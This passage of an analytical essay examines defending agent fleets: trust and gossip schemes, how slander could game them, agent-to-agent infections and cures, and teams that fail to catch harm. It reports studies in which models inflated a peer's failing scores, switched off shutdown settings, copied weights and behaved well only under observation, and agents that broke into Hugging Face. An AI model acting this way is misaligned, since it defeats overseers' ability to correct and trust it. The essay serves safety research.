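Most of the improvement comes from keeping a record of each peer. Gossip also helps considerably, presumably because an agent that has had a bad experience with a peer can warn others before they have one too.

Some of the other figures should be treated with caution. In the cooking game with GPT-4o, the success rates with a faulty agent and no defense are exactly 70%, 65%, 60%, 60%, 50% and 50% of the fault-free rates at the six levels of difficulty. Measured results would rarely give such round percentages, so these look more like estimates. The full system also has the same loss (4.8%) and recovery (93.4%) in the message-corruption test and in the experiment with parts removed, although the two used different faults.

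On the game's easiest level, with no faulty agent, the smaller Llama model succeeded 4% of the time in the ordinary setup and 72% with the framework. Detecting faulty agents could hardly produce such a gain when there were none, so much of the framework's benefit may come from better coordination.

The paper reports that the system identified the malicious agent in 94% of runs, but not what share of honest agents it wrongly isolated, and the first figure is of little use without the second. In a chart of trust over 15 rounds of gossip, eight honest agents stay above 0.9 while two malicious ones fall almost to zero. This is reassuring, but the chart covers only ten agents. In a fleet of 10,000, wrongly isolating 1% of the honest agents would remove about 100.

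The tests also used crude faults, such as swapped words, which are easier to notice than a plausible lie from a capable agent. The models tested are now well behind the best available, both at attacking and at monitoring.

### Earning trust and spending it

An attacker who knows the trust formula could behave well first to build up trust. In the example above, the peer had ten units of evidence, and nine assessments with a danger score of 0.6 would bring its trust below 0.5. If it had built up 1,000 units with the same 90% good share, this would take 884 such assessments. Darabi and colleagues acknowledge that the model adapts poorly because evidence accumulates indefinitely, and they plan to make old evidence fade. This would make a change of behavior show up sooner, but an agent caught misbehaving could also regain trust faster by waiting.

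As with any weighted sum, an agent can also offset bad behavior with good behavior. If the peer in the example sent enough friendly messages before the assessment to raise its safe counter from 2 to 10, its danger score would fall from 0.6 to −0.11, which counts as slightly safe.

An honest agent may lose trust for reporting an attack. When it warns another agent about a prompt injection, it may quote the malicious text, and an extractor that recognizes the text could record a known threat against the agent that sent the warning. A useful extractor has to recognize when an agent is quoting an attack rather than making one.

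### How slander could work

The averaging rule gives a dishonest agent a more direct way to harm an honest one. The following figures are calculations from the published formula, not test results. Suppose an agent gives an honest colleague a reputation of 0.9. It then gossips with a liar that reports zero. With a weight of 0.5, the new score is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45

One false report has halved the colleague's reputation, and a second would reduce it to about 0.23. If agents used the score of 0.45 as *T* when choosing their actions, the penalty for any positive danger score would be 5.5 times as large as before.

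The damage also spreads, because an agent that has accepted the false score then reports its own lowered score to others. Suppose that one of ten agents always reports zero for an eleventh, the other nine start at 0.9, and none of them interacts with the eleventh directly. In each round, each of the nine has a one-in-nine chance of choosing the liar, so their average score falls by about 5.6%. After 15 rounds it would be about 0.38. Darabi and colleagues point out that the averaging makes the agents converge on a shared opinion, but this opinion can be false.

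Direct experience repairs the damage, since an agent that works with the victim restores its own trust value for the victim. This may happen often enough in a group of ten. In a fleet of 10,000, an agent that works with 20 others has firsthand knowledge of only 0.2% of the fleet, and the rest of its table comes from other agents' reports. The table also becomes very large. Darabi and colleagues give it a row and a column for every agent, so a fleet of 10,000 needs 100 million numbers, or 400 megabytes per exchange at four bytes each.

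The published tests do not show how serious slander would be, because the faults they describe affect the agents' work on the task, not the reputations they report. Weighting each report by trust in its sender would help against agents that already have a bad reputation, but not against a liar that otherwise behaves well. If the victim's colleague trusted the liar at 0.9, the weight of the liar's report would fall only from 0.5 to 0.45, and the victim's score would still drop to about 0.5.

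A median is more robust. If an agent gathers five reports before changing a score, and four are 0.9 and one is zero, the median stays at 0.9. The liar would need two accomplices among the five to lower it, and Darabi and colleagues leave collusion to future work. Agents could also keep firsthand scores separate from those based on other agents' reports, or attach evidence that others can check, as Vigilante's machines did. A poor reputation, like a flag on a robot, is a better reason to examine an agent than to isolate it.

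### The central server behind the gossip

The framework's watchers are decentralized, but it depends on a central server to improve the feature extractor. In each round, the server sends the current version to selected agents, which train it on their private data and return encrypted updates. The server adds up the encrypted updates, decrypts only the total, and uses the average to produce the next version for all agents.

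This protects the agents' data, but it also prevents the server from inspecting a suspicious update. Darabi and colleagues expect peers to notice an agent whose updates do harm and to reduce its influence by lowering its reputation. But the published formula gives every selected agent's update the same weight, so a bad update could create the same blind spot in every watcher.

The agents also produce their own training labels, marking an interaction as abnormal if it causes a sharp fall in trust, especially when gossip confirms the fall. Successful slander could therefore enter the training data and train the extractor to classify honest behavior as a threat.

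They also label an interaction as abnormal if poor results follow it. This applies the danger model directly, since the outcome defines the harm, but it fails when misbehavior improves the results. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face to find answers to their test. If the reward had been the test score, any exchange of stolen credentials that helped them would have been followed by a good result, so this rule would not have labeled it abnormal.

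## Infections that spread between AI agents, and cures that spread after them

Misbehavior can spread through a fleet by ordinary contact between agents, just as false accusations can spread by gossip. An agent reads a message, file or image from another agent, begins to misbehave, and passes the material on. Researchers call this an infection. The agent's model does not change, because the harmful material stays in the agent's memory or in the text it is working on. An infected agent can recover if it loses that material.

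### One image among a million agents

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated fleets of up to a million agents that talked in pairs. Each agent had an album of images and a short record of its recent conversations. In every round, half of the agents each chose an image from their own album and asked a partner from the other half a question about it. The partner answered and added the image to its own album.

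The researchers then introduced a harmful image. Agents that held it usually chose it over their other images, and it made both partners repeat a harmful sentence. The other partner then had a copy too and could pass it on in a later round. In fleets of 256 agents with one infected at the start, between 81% and 91% of the agents repeated the sentence in round 16.

In the fleet of a million, the infection reached nearly every agent after 27 to 31 rounds. The paper's title correctly attributes this to a single image, but to save computing time, the researchers started with copies of that image in 1,024 albums rather than with a single infected agent.

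The agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small model from 2023 far behind current ones, and few real agents have such regular contact. The infection still reached almost all of the agents when half of them ran on a different model, which suggests that diversity may not protect a fleet as it was meant to in LISYS. However, the researchers had prepared the image for both models, so diversity may help more against an attacker who does not know which models the fleet uses.

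### The arithmetic of an outbreak

Gu and colleagues describe the spread with a standard epidemic equation. Let *c* be the share of agents that carry the image. Let β be the chance that a carrier who asks a question infects a healthy partner, and γ the chance that a carrier recovers in a given round, for instance because newer images push the harmful one out of its album. Then

d*c*/d*t* = β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 − γ*c*

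The first term represents new infections, and the second represents recoveries. The first contains a 2 because only half the agents ask questions in any round, and the factor 1 − *c* because a carrier can't infect a partner that already has the image.

Early in an outbreak almost every partner is healthy, so each carrier produces β/2 new carriers per round. If β/2 exceeds γ, the share of carriers that recover each round, the infection grows until it reaches a stable 1 − 2γ/β of the fleet. Otherwise it dies out. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, for example, three quarters of the fleet end up infected. To stop this infection, at least 40% of carriers would have to recover each round.

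For an infection that starts with one agent in a fleet of *N*, the number of rounds needed to reach a given share is

rounds = 2 ln(*N*) / (β − 2γ) + a constant

The constant does not depend on *N*. Because the logarithm grows slowly, a much larger fleet takes only a little longer to infect. If transmission never fails and no agent recovers, infecting a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. By the same formula, the million-agent run would have needed roughly 14 more rounds if it had started with one infected agent instead of 1,024.

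To see what this means for review, take a fleet of 10,000 agents with one carrier, perfect transmission and no recovery. Suppose that the operator examines 100 randomly chosen agents after each round with a check that never misses. The operator then has a slightly better than even chance of finding a carrier by round 8, when only 26 agents are infected. What happens next depends on how long the response takes:

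| Rounds between the first alarm and the response | Infected agents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26 |
| 5 | about 190 |
| 10 | about 1,300 |
| 15 | about 6,100 |
| 20 | about 9,700 |

Central review could therefore detect this kind of outbreak early while reading the records of only 1% of the fleet. Vigilante needed few detectors for the same reason, since a spreading infection soon reaches one. The weak point is the delay after detection, which is better measured in contacts between agents than in time. Twenty rounds take almost three weeks if agents exchange something once a day, but if they do so every minute, the rounds are over in less than the 30 minutes in which OpenAI aims to notify its staff of a worrying alert.

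### What later tests measured

Newer studies have estimated the rates in such models using more capable agents. *AgentWorm* (2026) assumes that every agent has five contacts per cycle. Attacks succeeded in 40% to 84% of attempts, depending on the agents' underlying model, so each infected agent would initially infect 2.0 to 4.2 others per cycle. Even with the most resistant model and 5% of infected agents cleaned up per cycle, the infection settled at about 95% of the fleet. These figures depend heavily on the assumed five contacts. With one contact per cycle, the initial growth would be a fifth as fast.

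*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) examines personal assistants connected only through the documents their users exchange. In the largest simulations, 30 assistants worked for up to 60 time steps, and three received an infected document at the start. The infection reached between 60% and 100% of the assistants, depending on the model and the run.

Each assistant infected early in a run infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, but the number varied widely. About 53% infected nobody, while the most infectious fifth caused 69% of the spread. The number of infected assistants grew by about one every two steps instead of doubling at regular intervals, because assistants seldom came across an infected document. Epidemic models that assume everyone meets everyone at random can therefore overestimate how fast an infection spreads. A defender could also take advantage of this uneven spread by screening the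 most widely read documents first.

Recovery was harder than expected from the simple equation. One document kept infecting new readers for 41 steps and caused 22 of the 30 infections in its run. Clearing an assistant's memory does not end such an outbreak, because the next document it reads can reinfect it. A filter that screened new memories caught all the infected ones from the main test, but it also flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that looked like instructions, a false-positive rate of 17% on a small and deliberately difficult sample.

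Such infections have also appeared outside studies of epidemics. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a September 2026 report in which OpenAI described malicious instructions that copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages. The instructions emerged while OpenAI was training its models against attacks, and OpenAI observed no effects outside simulated tools.

An outbreak may not need an attacker. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent may rarely invent a forbidden shortcut but readily follow one that another agent has started. They offer this as a possible explanation for the message board that OpenAI's agents used before they broke into Hugging Face. According to an investigation they cite, by the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack.

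The test had 20 scenarios. In each one, an agent either received a normal task, received a harmful request directly, or took over a harmful task that another model had left half finished. Agents using the four models in the main comparison did harm in 0% to 5% of the normal tasks and 40% to 95% of the inherited ones. The rates for inherited tasks were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than for direct requests, so testing only direct requests would underestimate the danger.

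In the simplest version of their model, the number of agents that one affected agent goes on to affect is

*R* = *d* × *q*

where *d* is the number of other agents it passes work to before it recovers or someone stops it, and *q* is the chance that each of them adopts the behavior. An outbreak can keep growing only if *R* is above 1. If the measured 40% to 95% is a fair estimate of *q*, then *d* must stay below 2.5 for the most resistant model and below about 1.05 for the least.

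Making the first deviation rarer does not change *R*. If one run in a million goes wrong by itself, a fleet that completes 100,000 runs a day will still produce such a run about every ten days. Wu, Ying and colleagues therefore recommend training agents to resist and correct inherited bad behavior, and closing unintended communication paths. They found that the default settings of one common testing tool allowed two supposedly separate agent environments to exchange data. Turning off network access for the receiving environment blocked the exchange.

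They did not observe an outbreak. The half-finished tasks came from a model modified to refuse less, and each model attempted each scenario only once per condition. The test shows that one step toward an outbreak is easy, but agents would also have to find one another and keep passing the behavior on.

### Cowpox, a cure that spreads

The condition for an outbreak suggests two defenses: making infection less likely and speeding up recovery. In *Cowpox*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attempted both with a cure that spreads through the same conversations as the infection. They named it after the mild disease Edward Jenner used to protect people against smallpox.

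The defender needs to control only a few agents, which is useful when a fleet's agents belong to different owners. A Cowpox agent takes part in conversations like any other, but a language model checks its answers for harmful content. When an answer looks suspicious, the Cowpox agent produces a cure, an image that leads to normal answers but that infected agents choose even more readily than the harmful one. The agent makes the cure from either the harmful image, which may still contain useful information, or a harmless image in its own records.

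An infected agent that receives the cure starts choosing it over the harmful image, so it spreads the cure instead of the infection. A healthy agent that receives the cure is protected until newer images push it out of the agent's album.

The recovery proof divides the fleet into healthy, infected and cured agents. Let *i* be the infected share and *k* the cured share. Let ε be the chance that a cured agent converts an infected partner, and η the chance that an infected agent converts a cured one. The cured share then changes at the rate

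d*k*/d*t* = *k* × (ε(1 − *k*) − η*i*) / 2

The infected and cured shares together cannot exceed 1, so 1 − *k* is at least *i*. If ε is greater than η, the expression in parentheses is therefore positive until every agent is cured. This means the infection eventually disappears if the cure converts infected agents more easily than the infection converts cured ones.

The proof assumes a very large fleet whose agents have unlimited conversation histories and never recover on their own, whereas the agents in the experiments remembered only three conversations. It also covers only the final state, not how many agents misbehave before the fleet reaches it.

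That number was high in the experiments, which used 128 agents, four of them with Cowpox. The ranges cover four versions of the attack and both ways of making the cure:

| Measure | Without Cowpox | With four Cowpox agents |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share infected at one time | 99–100% | 55–78% |
| Share infected in round 50 | 94–99% | 0–3% |
| Share infected at least once by round 32 | 94–100% | 84–92% |

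Cowpox ended the outbreak, but only after most of the fleet had caught the infection. That may be acceptable if infected agents only write nonsense to one another, but the cure arrives too late if each sends one false police tip. More Cowpox agents helped, because one of them met the infection sooner. With 16, peak infection fell to about 40%.

The check on answers was mediocre. A single check was 85% accurate, and accuracy rose to 89% when any of three checks could raise the alarm. Wu and colleagues report false-positive rates of 2.8% and 7.9%, but in both cases the false-positive rate, miss rate and accuracy add up to exactly 100%, so these rates seem to be shares of all test cases. The share of harmless answers that the check flagged would then be higher.

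Cowpox's developers expect false alarms to matter little because so few agents run the check. However, a mistaken cure can spread beyond the Cowpox agent that made it. In a fleet without an infection, agents answered test questions about as well with Cowpox as without it, which suggests that such mistakes do little harm.

Wu and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who obtained the cure, used it to make a stronger infection, and released that infection in round 65. The second outbreak peaked much lower than the first. Wu and colleagues argue that the defender has a lasting advantage, since an infectious image must spread and cause harm while a cure only has to spread. This makes it plausible that a cure exists for every such infection. But the defender has to produce the cure after the infection appears, and agents misbehave in the meantime.

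### Cleaning each agent separately

The recovery proof shows that every agent ends up holding the cure, but not that every agent becomes healthy again. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) makes this its main objection. A cure works by making agents prefer one image, so as it spreads, they all choose that image and their conversations become alike. The harmful image can remain in their albums, though suppressed. Wu and colleagues had themselves warned of monotonous conversations and of information that the cure could not restore.

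Ma and colleagues measured the variety of images that agents chose over 64 rounds and compared it with the variety in an unattacked fleet. An undefended fleet kept 27% to 29% of the normal variety, and a fleet with Cowpox kept 41% to 60%. The text of the conversations supports the objection less well than the image choices do. With Cowpox, the conversations covered about as wide a range of meanings as in the unattacked fleet, although their average meaning had shifted.

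Their alternative sends nothing between agents. Before talking to others, each agent rehearses conversations with itself while playing several different characters. A healthy agent's characters choose different images and talk about different things, while an infected agent's characters keep choosing the same image and giving similar answers. The agent counts as infected if both its choices and its answers vary less than a threshold taken from healthy fleets.

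The agent then cleans its album. If its behavior has just changed sharply, the harmful image is probably the newest one, so the agent deletes that image and the latest conversation. Otherwise it divides the album in half, tests each half by rehearsal, and keeps dividing any half that appears infected. Once a suspicious group has three or fewer images, the agent deletes them all.

In fleets of 128 agents, no more than 5.5% ever became infected, and in most tests none did. However, the infection results for two different models, InternVL2 and InstructBLIP, are identical in every column. This suggests a copying error, so those figures need checking.

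Rehearsal with four characters also roughly doubled the running time, and every agent has to do it, whereas Cowpox needed only 3% of the fleet. In a separate test of 800 agents, the diagnosis caught 88% to 100% of infected agents and wrongly flagged 5.7% to 7.1% of healthy ones. Ma and colleagues write that 70% of these agents were infected, but their precision figures fit an infected share of 30%.

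Either share is far above what an operator would normally face. In a fleet of 10,000 with one infected agent, a false-positive rate of 6% would flag about 600 healthy agents each time the whole fleet checked itself, and each of them would then start deleting its own memories. In a test of the cleaning step, agents removed 98% of the harmful images but also about a fifth of the harmless ones. Deleting harmless memories is a milder autoimmune failure than shutting healthy agents down, but it would recur with every check.

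An attacker could also try to avoid the diagnosis, which looks for agents that have become repetitive. For instance, an infection that acted only when an agent handled payments would leave most of the agent's rehearsed conversations as varied as before.

### Vaccines for a whole fleet

Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Native Immune System*, propose a much broader design that combines defenses inside each agent with a way to share them. It has six layers:

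| Layer | Counterpart in the body | Function |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Hardware trust root | DNA repair | Proves an agent's identity and that nobody has altered its software |
| 1. Barrier immunity | Skin | Isolates agents and cleans inputs before an agent reasons about them |
| 2. Innate defense | Cells that respond to any invader | Applies fixed rules and recognizes known attacks |
| 3. Adaptive defense | T cells and antibodies | Produces new defenses against new attacks |
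| 4. Ecological governance | Surveillance between cells | Audits messages and trust between agents |
| 5. Collective immunity | Memory cells | Shares defenses across the fleet |

A *vaccine* in this design is any defense against a particular attack. Some vaccines are rules, such as a list of permitted tools. Others change the model's internal calculations, either by adding a fixed adjustment while it runs or by attaching a small set of extra weights. Shen and colleagues expect these internal changes to be harder for an attacker to talk an agent out of. Rules are easier to read and reverse, which matters when an operator has to find out why agents have stopped working.

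Each agent audits its own reasoning, use of memory and tool calls. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it proposes several small changes as possible vaccines. A component called the Thymus Simulator tests each one on a collection of harmless behavior, much as LISYS tested its random detectors on normal traffic. The main measure is the *autoimmunity rate*, the vaccine's false-positive rate on that collection.

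A vaccine passes if this rate is below a tolerance, typically 1% to 5%, and the agent's reasoning remains about as consistent with its goal as before. The agent then adopts the vaccine and sends it to its peers.

This tolerance is far too high for a large fleet. Suppose that 10,000 agents each take 1,000 checked actions a day, nearly all of them harmless. An autoimmunity rate of 1% would wrongly block 100,000 of these 10 million actions every day, or ten per agent. A rate of 5% would block 500,000. The tolerance is an upper limit, and a vaccine against a narrow attack might block far fewer, but one that blocked this many would still pass the test.

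To keep wrongful blocks down to about ten a day across the whole fleet, a vaccine could wrongly block only one in a million harmless actions. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, an operator must test the vaccine on about 300 randomly chosen harmless actions and find no wrongful blocks. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million takes about three million actions, again with no wrongful blocks. The test actions must also resemble what the agents will do after the vaccine arrives.

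The harmless actions that vaccines block also add up. If ten vaccines each block a different 1% of harmless actions, the fleet loses 10% of them. For vaccines made of extra weights, Shen and colleagues require the combined rate of blocked harmless actions to stay below the tolerance. The same limit should apply to vaccines made of rules, and each new vaccine would then leave less room for the next.

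The proposal is a blueprint. Its authors report no large-scale experiments, and they have not measured autoimmunity rates or how quickly vaccines would respond to an attack. They do offer an epidemic model, in which *S*, *I*, *R* and *V* are the susceptible, infected, recovered and vaccinated agents:

d*S*/d*t* = −β*SI* + γ*R* − δ*VS*

d*I*/d*t* = β*SI* − σ*I*

d*R*/d*t* = σ*I* − γ*R*

d*V*/d*t* = δ*VS* + η*H* − ω*V*

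Here σ is the recovery rate, γ is now the rate at which recovered agents lose their resistance, and δ measures the effect of vaccines. The term η*H* represents newly produced vaccines, and ω is the rate at which protection fades.

Agents in such a model should only move from one group to another, so the four equations should add up to zero, but they add up to η*H* − ω*V*. New vaccines therefore create agents from nothing, and agents whose protection fades disappear instead of becoming susceptible again. If all 10,000 agents had a vaccine that faded by 10% a day, and no new vaccines followed, only about 500 agents would be left after a month. A simple fix is to take newly vaccinated agents out of *S* and return agents to it when they lose protection. Without this change, the model can't predict how many vaccines a fleet needs.

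### When the cure carries the harm

Any channel for cures lets one agent change the behavior of many others, which is also what an infection requires. In Cowpox, agents adopt the cure because they prefer it, and nothing checks who made it. The adaptive attacker exploited this by turning the cure into a new infection. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that compromised peers could distribute malicious vaccines. One that alters a model's internal calculations could do more damage than an ordinary message and would be harder to notice.

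Their design attaches two safeguards to every vaccine. One is a signature that depends on the sender's hardware, which receivers verify before they load the vaccine. It keeps outsiders from publishing vaccines and lets an operator trace a bad one to its source. But the hardware check covers an agent's identity, program and configuration, while the infections in this section are in its memory or its current text. An infected agent with intact software could therefore sign a harmful vaccine with a valid key.

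The other safeguard is an expiry date. Its stated purpose is to remove outdated defenses, and it also limits how long a harmful one can operate, but it doesn't reduce the harm done before that date. In the example, a vaccine that blocked 1% of harmless actions would block 100,000 of them even if it expired after a day. Very short expiry dates would also require constant renewals, and if an attacker interrupted them, the whole fleet would lose its protection at about the same time.

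Testing each vaccine on harmless behavior would catch many honest mistakes, like those behind the faulty updates to ordinary computers. It would miss a vaccine designed to let an attack through, because such a vaccine blocks no harmless behavior and so has an autoimmunity rate of zero. Receivers would also need to repeat earlier attacks and confirm that their existing defenses still work. In the proposed design, receivers verify the signature before deploying a vaccine but audit its effect only afterward. It is safer to test before acting, as Vigilante's machines did with alerts.

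*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) describes another design based on biology, in which an agent's trust in a piece of content depends only on where the content came from. This would keep agents from accepting a shared document as a vaccine just because it is labeled as one, but it would not protect them from a trusted agent that has become infected.

As with shared alerts, an operator can reduce that remaining risk by letting only temporary bans on particular actions spread automatically. A malicious vaccine could then interrupt work but could not give agents new instructions or switch off other defenses. The bans would still have to arrive within a few rounds of contact to stop an infection as fast as the one in *Agent Smith*.

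## AI agents watching other AI agents

A language model can read another agent's work and judge whether it is safe or honest, which the detectors in LISYS, pH and the robot swarms could not do. Every agent in a fleet could therefore watch the others. But this helps only if agents check what the others are doing and act on what they find, and recent experiments show that they often do neither.

### Teams that acted less safely than one agent

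In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to single AI agents and to teams of agents running on the same model. For the two software tasks, a team had one manager and eight coders. The manager divided the job into eight parts, one for each coder. The coders shared a workspace but could not message one another. None of the agents was hostile, and they all worked toward the same goal.

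In one task, the agents wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 example records, and the researchers tested the program on 100 others, including 28 patients with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were instructed to make the program catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000.

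No program could both stay within the budget and catch 27 of the 28 sepsis cases. The budget covered treatment for only 14 patients, so a program that kept to it would miss at least half of the cases. Catching 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between cost and safety, which was scored as the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

In the other task, the agents wrote a program that recommended 50 news articles from a set of 90, half of which were misinformation. The agents were told to aim for many views and little misinformation, but the most viewed articles were mostly misinformation. Here the safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

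Srinivasan and colleagues ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times. Teams scored lower than single agents with every model, by very different amounts:

| Model | Team's shortfall on the sepsis task | Team's shortfall on the news task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 points | 15 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point | 14 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points | 12 points |
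| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points | 17 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 points | 3 points |

For Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the shortfall on the sepsis task meant 16 or 17 more missed cases out of 28, but it had the smallest shortfall on the news task. An operator therefore can't predict how safely a team will act from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different job.

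The safety score ignores false alarms. A sepsis program that treated every patient would score 100%, and 31% of the sepsis runs did score 100%. A higher score may therefore reflect more caution rather than better judgment.

### How responsibility got lost

In psychology, *diffusion of responsibility* is the tendency of people in a group to do less about a problem because someone else might deal with it. Srinivasan and colleagues looked for it in the teams by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the agents' transcripts. For each run, the model recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, seen the program harm patients, and tried to fix it. The model also recorded agents that left the problem to someone else or argued that it needed no fixing. It had to support every finding with a quotation.

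Teams generally tested less than agents working alone, discovered less harm and were less likely to fix what they discovered. Averaged over the five models, at least one agent discovered harm in only 27% of the teams' sepsis runs and 7% of their news runs. Agents in teams often kept to their assigned part even when they saw harm they would have fixed alone. This is usually good behavior, since operators do not want agents rewriting files outside their task, but in these teams it meant that no agent looked after the work as a whole.

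On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. Adjusting for testing, discovery and attempted fixes reduced the gap to 4 points, so these behaviors could account for 84% of it. On the news task they could account for only 16%, which was not statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation for the gap on the sepsis task but a weak one on the news task. Even the 84% may overstate its effect, because the researchers randomized the team designs but not the behaviors.

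*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports a related effect on reasoning problems, in an experiment where the agents could not exchange messages. This suggests that a model may put in less effort merely because it expects others to be involved.

### A safety lead and a safety document

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to make the teams as safe as single agents. In one version, the manager made one of the eight coders the *safety lead*, responsible for the safety of the whole system and free to change any file. In another, the manager wrote down safety requirements for the whole system before dividing the work, and gave this document to every coder. A third version added a group chat. The table shows the average gain over an ordinary team:

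| Change | Gain on the sepsis task | Gain on the news task | Share of the sepsis gain explained by testing, discovery and fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points | 4.3 points | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 1.5 points | 76% |
| Safety document | 15.2 points | 5.3 points | 6% |
| Lead and document | 31.8 points | 8.5 points | 62% |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 points | 12.4 points | 84% |

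The lead and the document seem to work in different ways. A lead is responsible for testing the finished program and repairing it. The document hardly changed how often agents tested, but probably made each coder's decisions more cautious. Neither was reliable alone, but using both brought teams' scores close to those of single agents in nearly every case. The exception was Opus 4.6 on the news task, where the team remained 8 points behind.

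The group chat's effect varied widely around its average. On the sepsis task, it recovered 54 of the roughly 60 points that Mythos Preview teams had lost, but Opus 4.6 teams did slightly worse with it.

Having agents criticize each other's work did not reliably help either. The researchers tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and review by the manager. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The results may have been poor because each review started from one coder's part, while missed sepsis cases appear only when the complete program runs on real patients.

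Two other failures matter even more for distributed detection. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the system's safety did not close the gap, and neither did requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager. A duty to report achieves little if no agent runs the test that would reveal the problem. An operator may therefore gain little by asking every agent in a fleet to watch the others on top of its own work. Giving a few agents the job of watching, with the authority to act, looks more promising. The tests did not cover an attacker taking control of the safety lead, which could have let the attacker change any file.

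The researchers also had teams of 11 or 12 agents write consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom wanted help with unethical projects such as getting around sanctions. An AI judge scored the proposals for ethics from 1 to 7. Teams using Opus 4.1 scored clearly lower than a single agent, but adding an independent ethics lead raised their scores above the single agent's. Opus 4.7 teams also scored lower than a single agent in some tests, and the other models had smaller gaps. All the agents in the study ran on Claude models, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

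Agents that do more than their own task can cause trouble too. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes agents that did each other favors outside the intended workflow. This continued even when agents were told to send requests only to administrators, because agents that controlled a resource still acted on requests they saw in a shared channel. Restricting the agents that fulfilled these requests stopped it. But an agent that attends only to its own task is more likely to overlook harm elsewhere, as the coders did. A safety lead reduces this conflict because only that agent needs permission to go beyond its task.

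### Agents that protect each other from shutdown

An agent that discovers a problem may still hide it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that all of them sometimes protected another AI agent from being shut down. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) quotes Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley: "The peer preservation was not mentioned in the prompt at all."

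In a typical scenario, the model under test scored 20 answers from another agent against a benchmark. The answers were bad enough to fail, which would get the other agent shut down, and researchers checked whether the model inflated the score. In other scenarios, the model under test could switch off the shutdown setting in a configuration file, or copy the other agent's model to a different server before someone deleted it. One scenario tested whether the model behaved differently when it believed people were monitoring it. According to Fortune, some models pretended to grade accurately when they thought people were watching and adjusted the scores when they thought nobody was.

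The models also saw a record of how well they had worked with the other agent, summed up as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. They protected agents with good records more often. The replication *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* tested five of the eight models and found the same trend in most scenarios. The direction of the effect is better established than its size, because the replication's rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original ones, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20.

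The replication also replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the human received about as much protection as the AI agent, which makes loyalty among AI systems an unlikely explanation for this protection. The models may instead be reluctant to give low scores that have severe consequences.

Leniency toward trusted peers is a problem for a fleet, whatever its cause. Reputation systems such as the one Darabi and colleagues proposed give each agent a record of its peers, which might lead a watcher to overlook misbehavior by the agents most familiar to it. An operator could reduce this risk by asking watchers narrow factual questions, such as how many of 20 answers were correct, without revealing the watched agent's history or what will happen to that agent. A capable model may still infer the consequences.

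Some of the shielding is easy to detect. When Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 considered a shutdown unethical, they sometimes openly refused the task. The replication also found that in 99% of the runs where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its written reasoning acknowledged a conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead. Someone who read the watcher's reasoning as well as its verdict could have noticed the misbehavior.

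Training may change the form of shielding more than its amount. The replication tested a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of training. The rates of its four kinds of misbehavior added up to 16.3% at the first stage and 15.1% at the last. The rate of copying a model to another server fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, but the rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. Testing for only one kind of misbehavior would have been a misleading way to measure progress.

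### Five watchers and one mistake

If one watcher may be lenient or mistaken, an operator can ask several and follow the majority. Suppose five watchers each catch 80% of harmful runs and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three of the five flag a harmful run is

10 × 0.8<sup>3</sup> × 0.2<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.8<sup>4</sup> × 0.2 + 0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.94

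If five watchers judge independently, and each catches 80% of misbehaving agents and wrongly flags 1% of well-behaved ones, a majority vote catches about 94% and wrongly flags about 1 in 100,000. But if the watchers are copies that always reach the same verdict, five do no better than one.

Most real groups fall somewhere between. In a simple model, all five watchers share a single verdict on a share ρ of runs and judge the rest independently. In this model, ρ is also the correlation between any two watchers' mistakes. The table applies it to the earlier fleet, which completes 100,000 runs a day, ten of them harmful:

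| Runs with a shared verdict (ρ) | Detection rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94% | about 1 | 90% |
| 1% | 94% | about 11 | 46% |
| 10% | 93% | about 101 | 8% |
| 50% | 87% | about 500 | 2% |
| 100% | 80% | about 1,000 | 0.8% |

Most of the loss in the vote's reliability occurs at low correlation. A correlation of 10% hardly changes the detection rate but multiplies false alarms by a hundred, so an operator who looked only at detection would not notice that the vote had stopped working.

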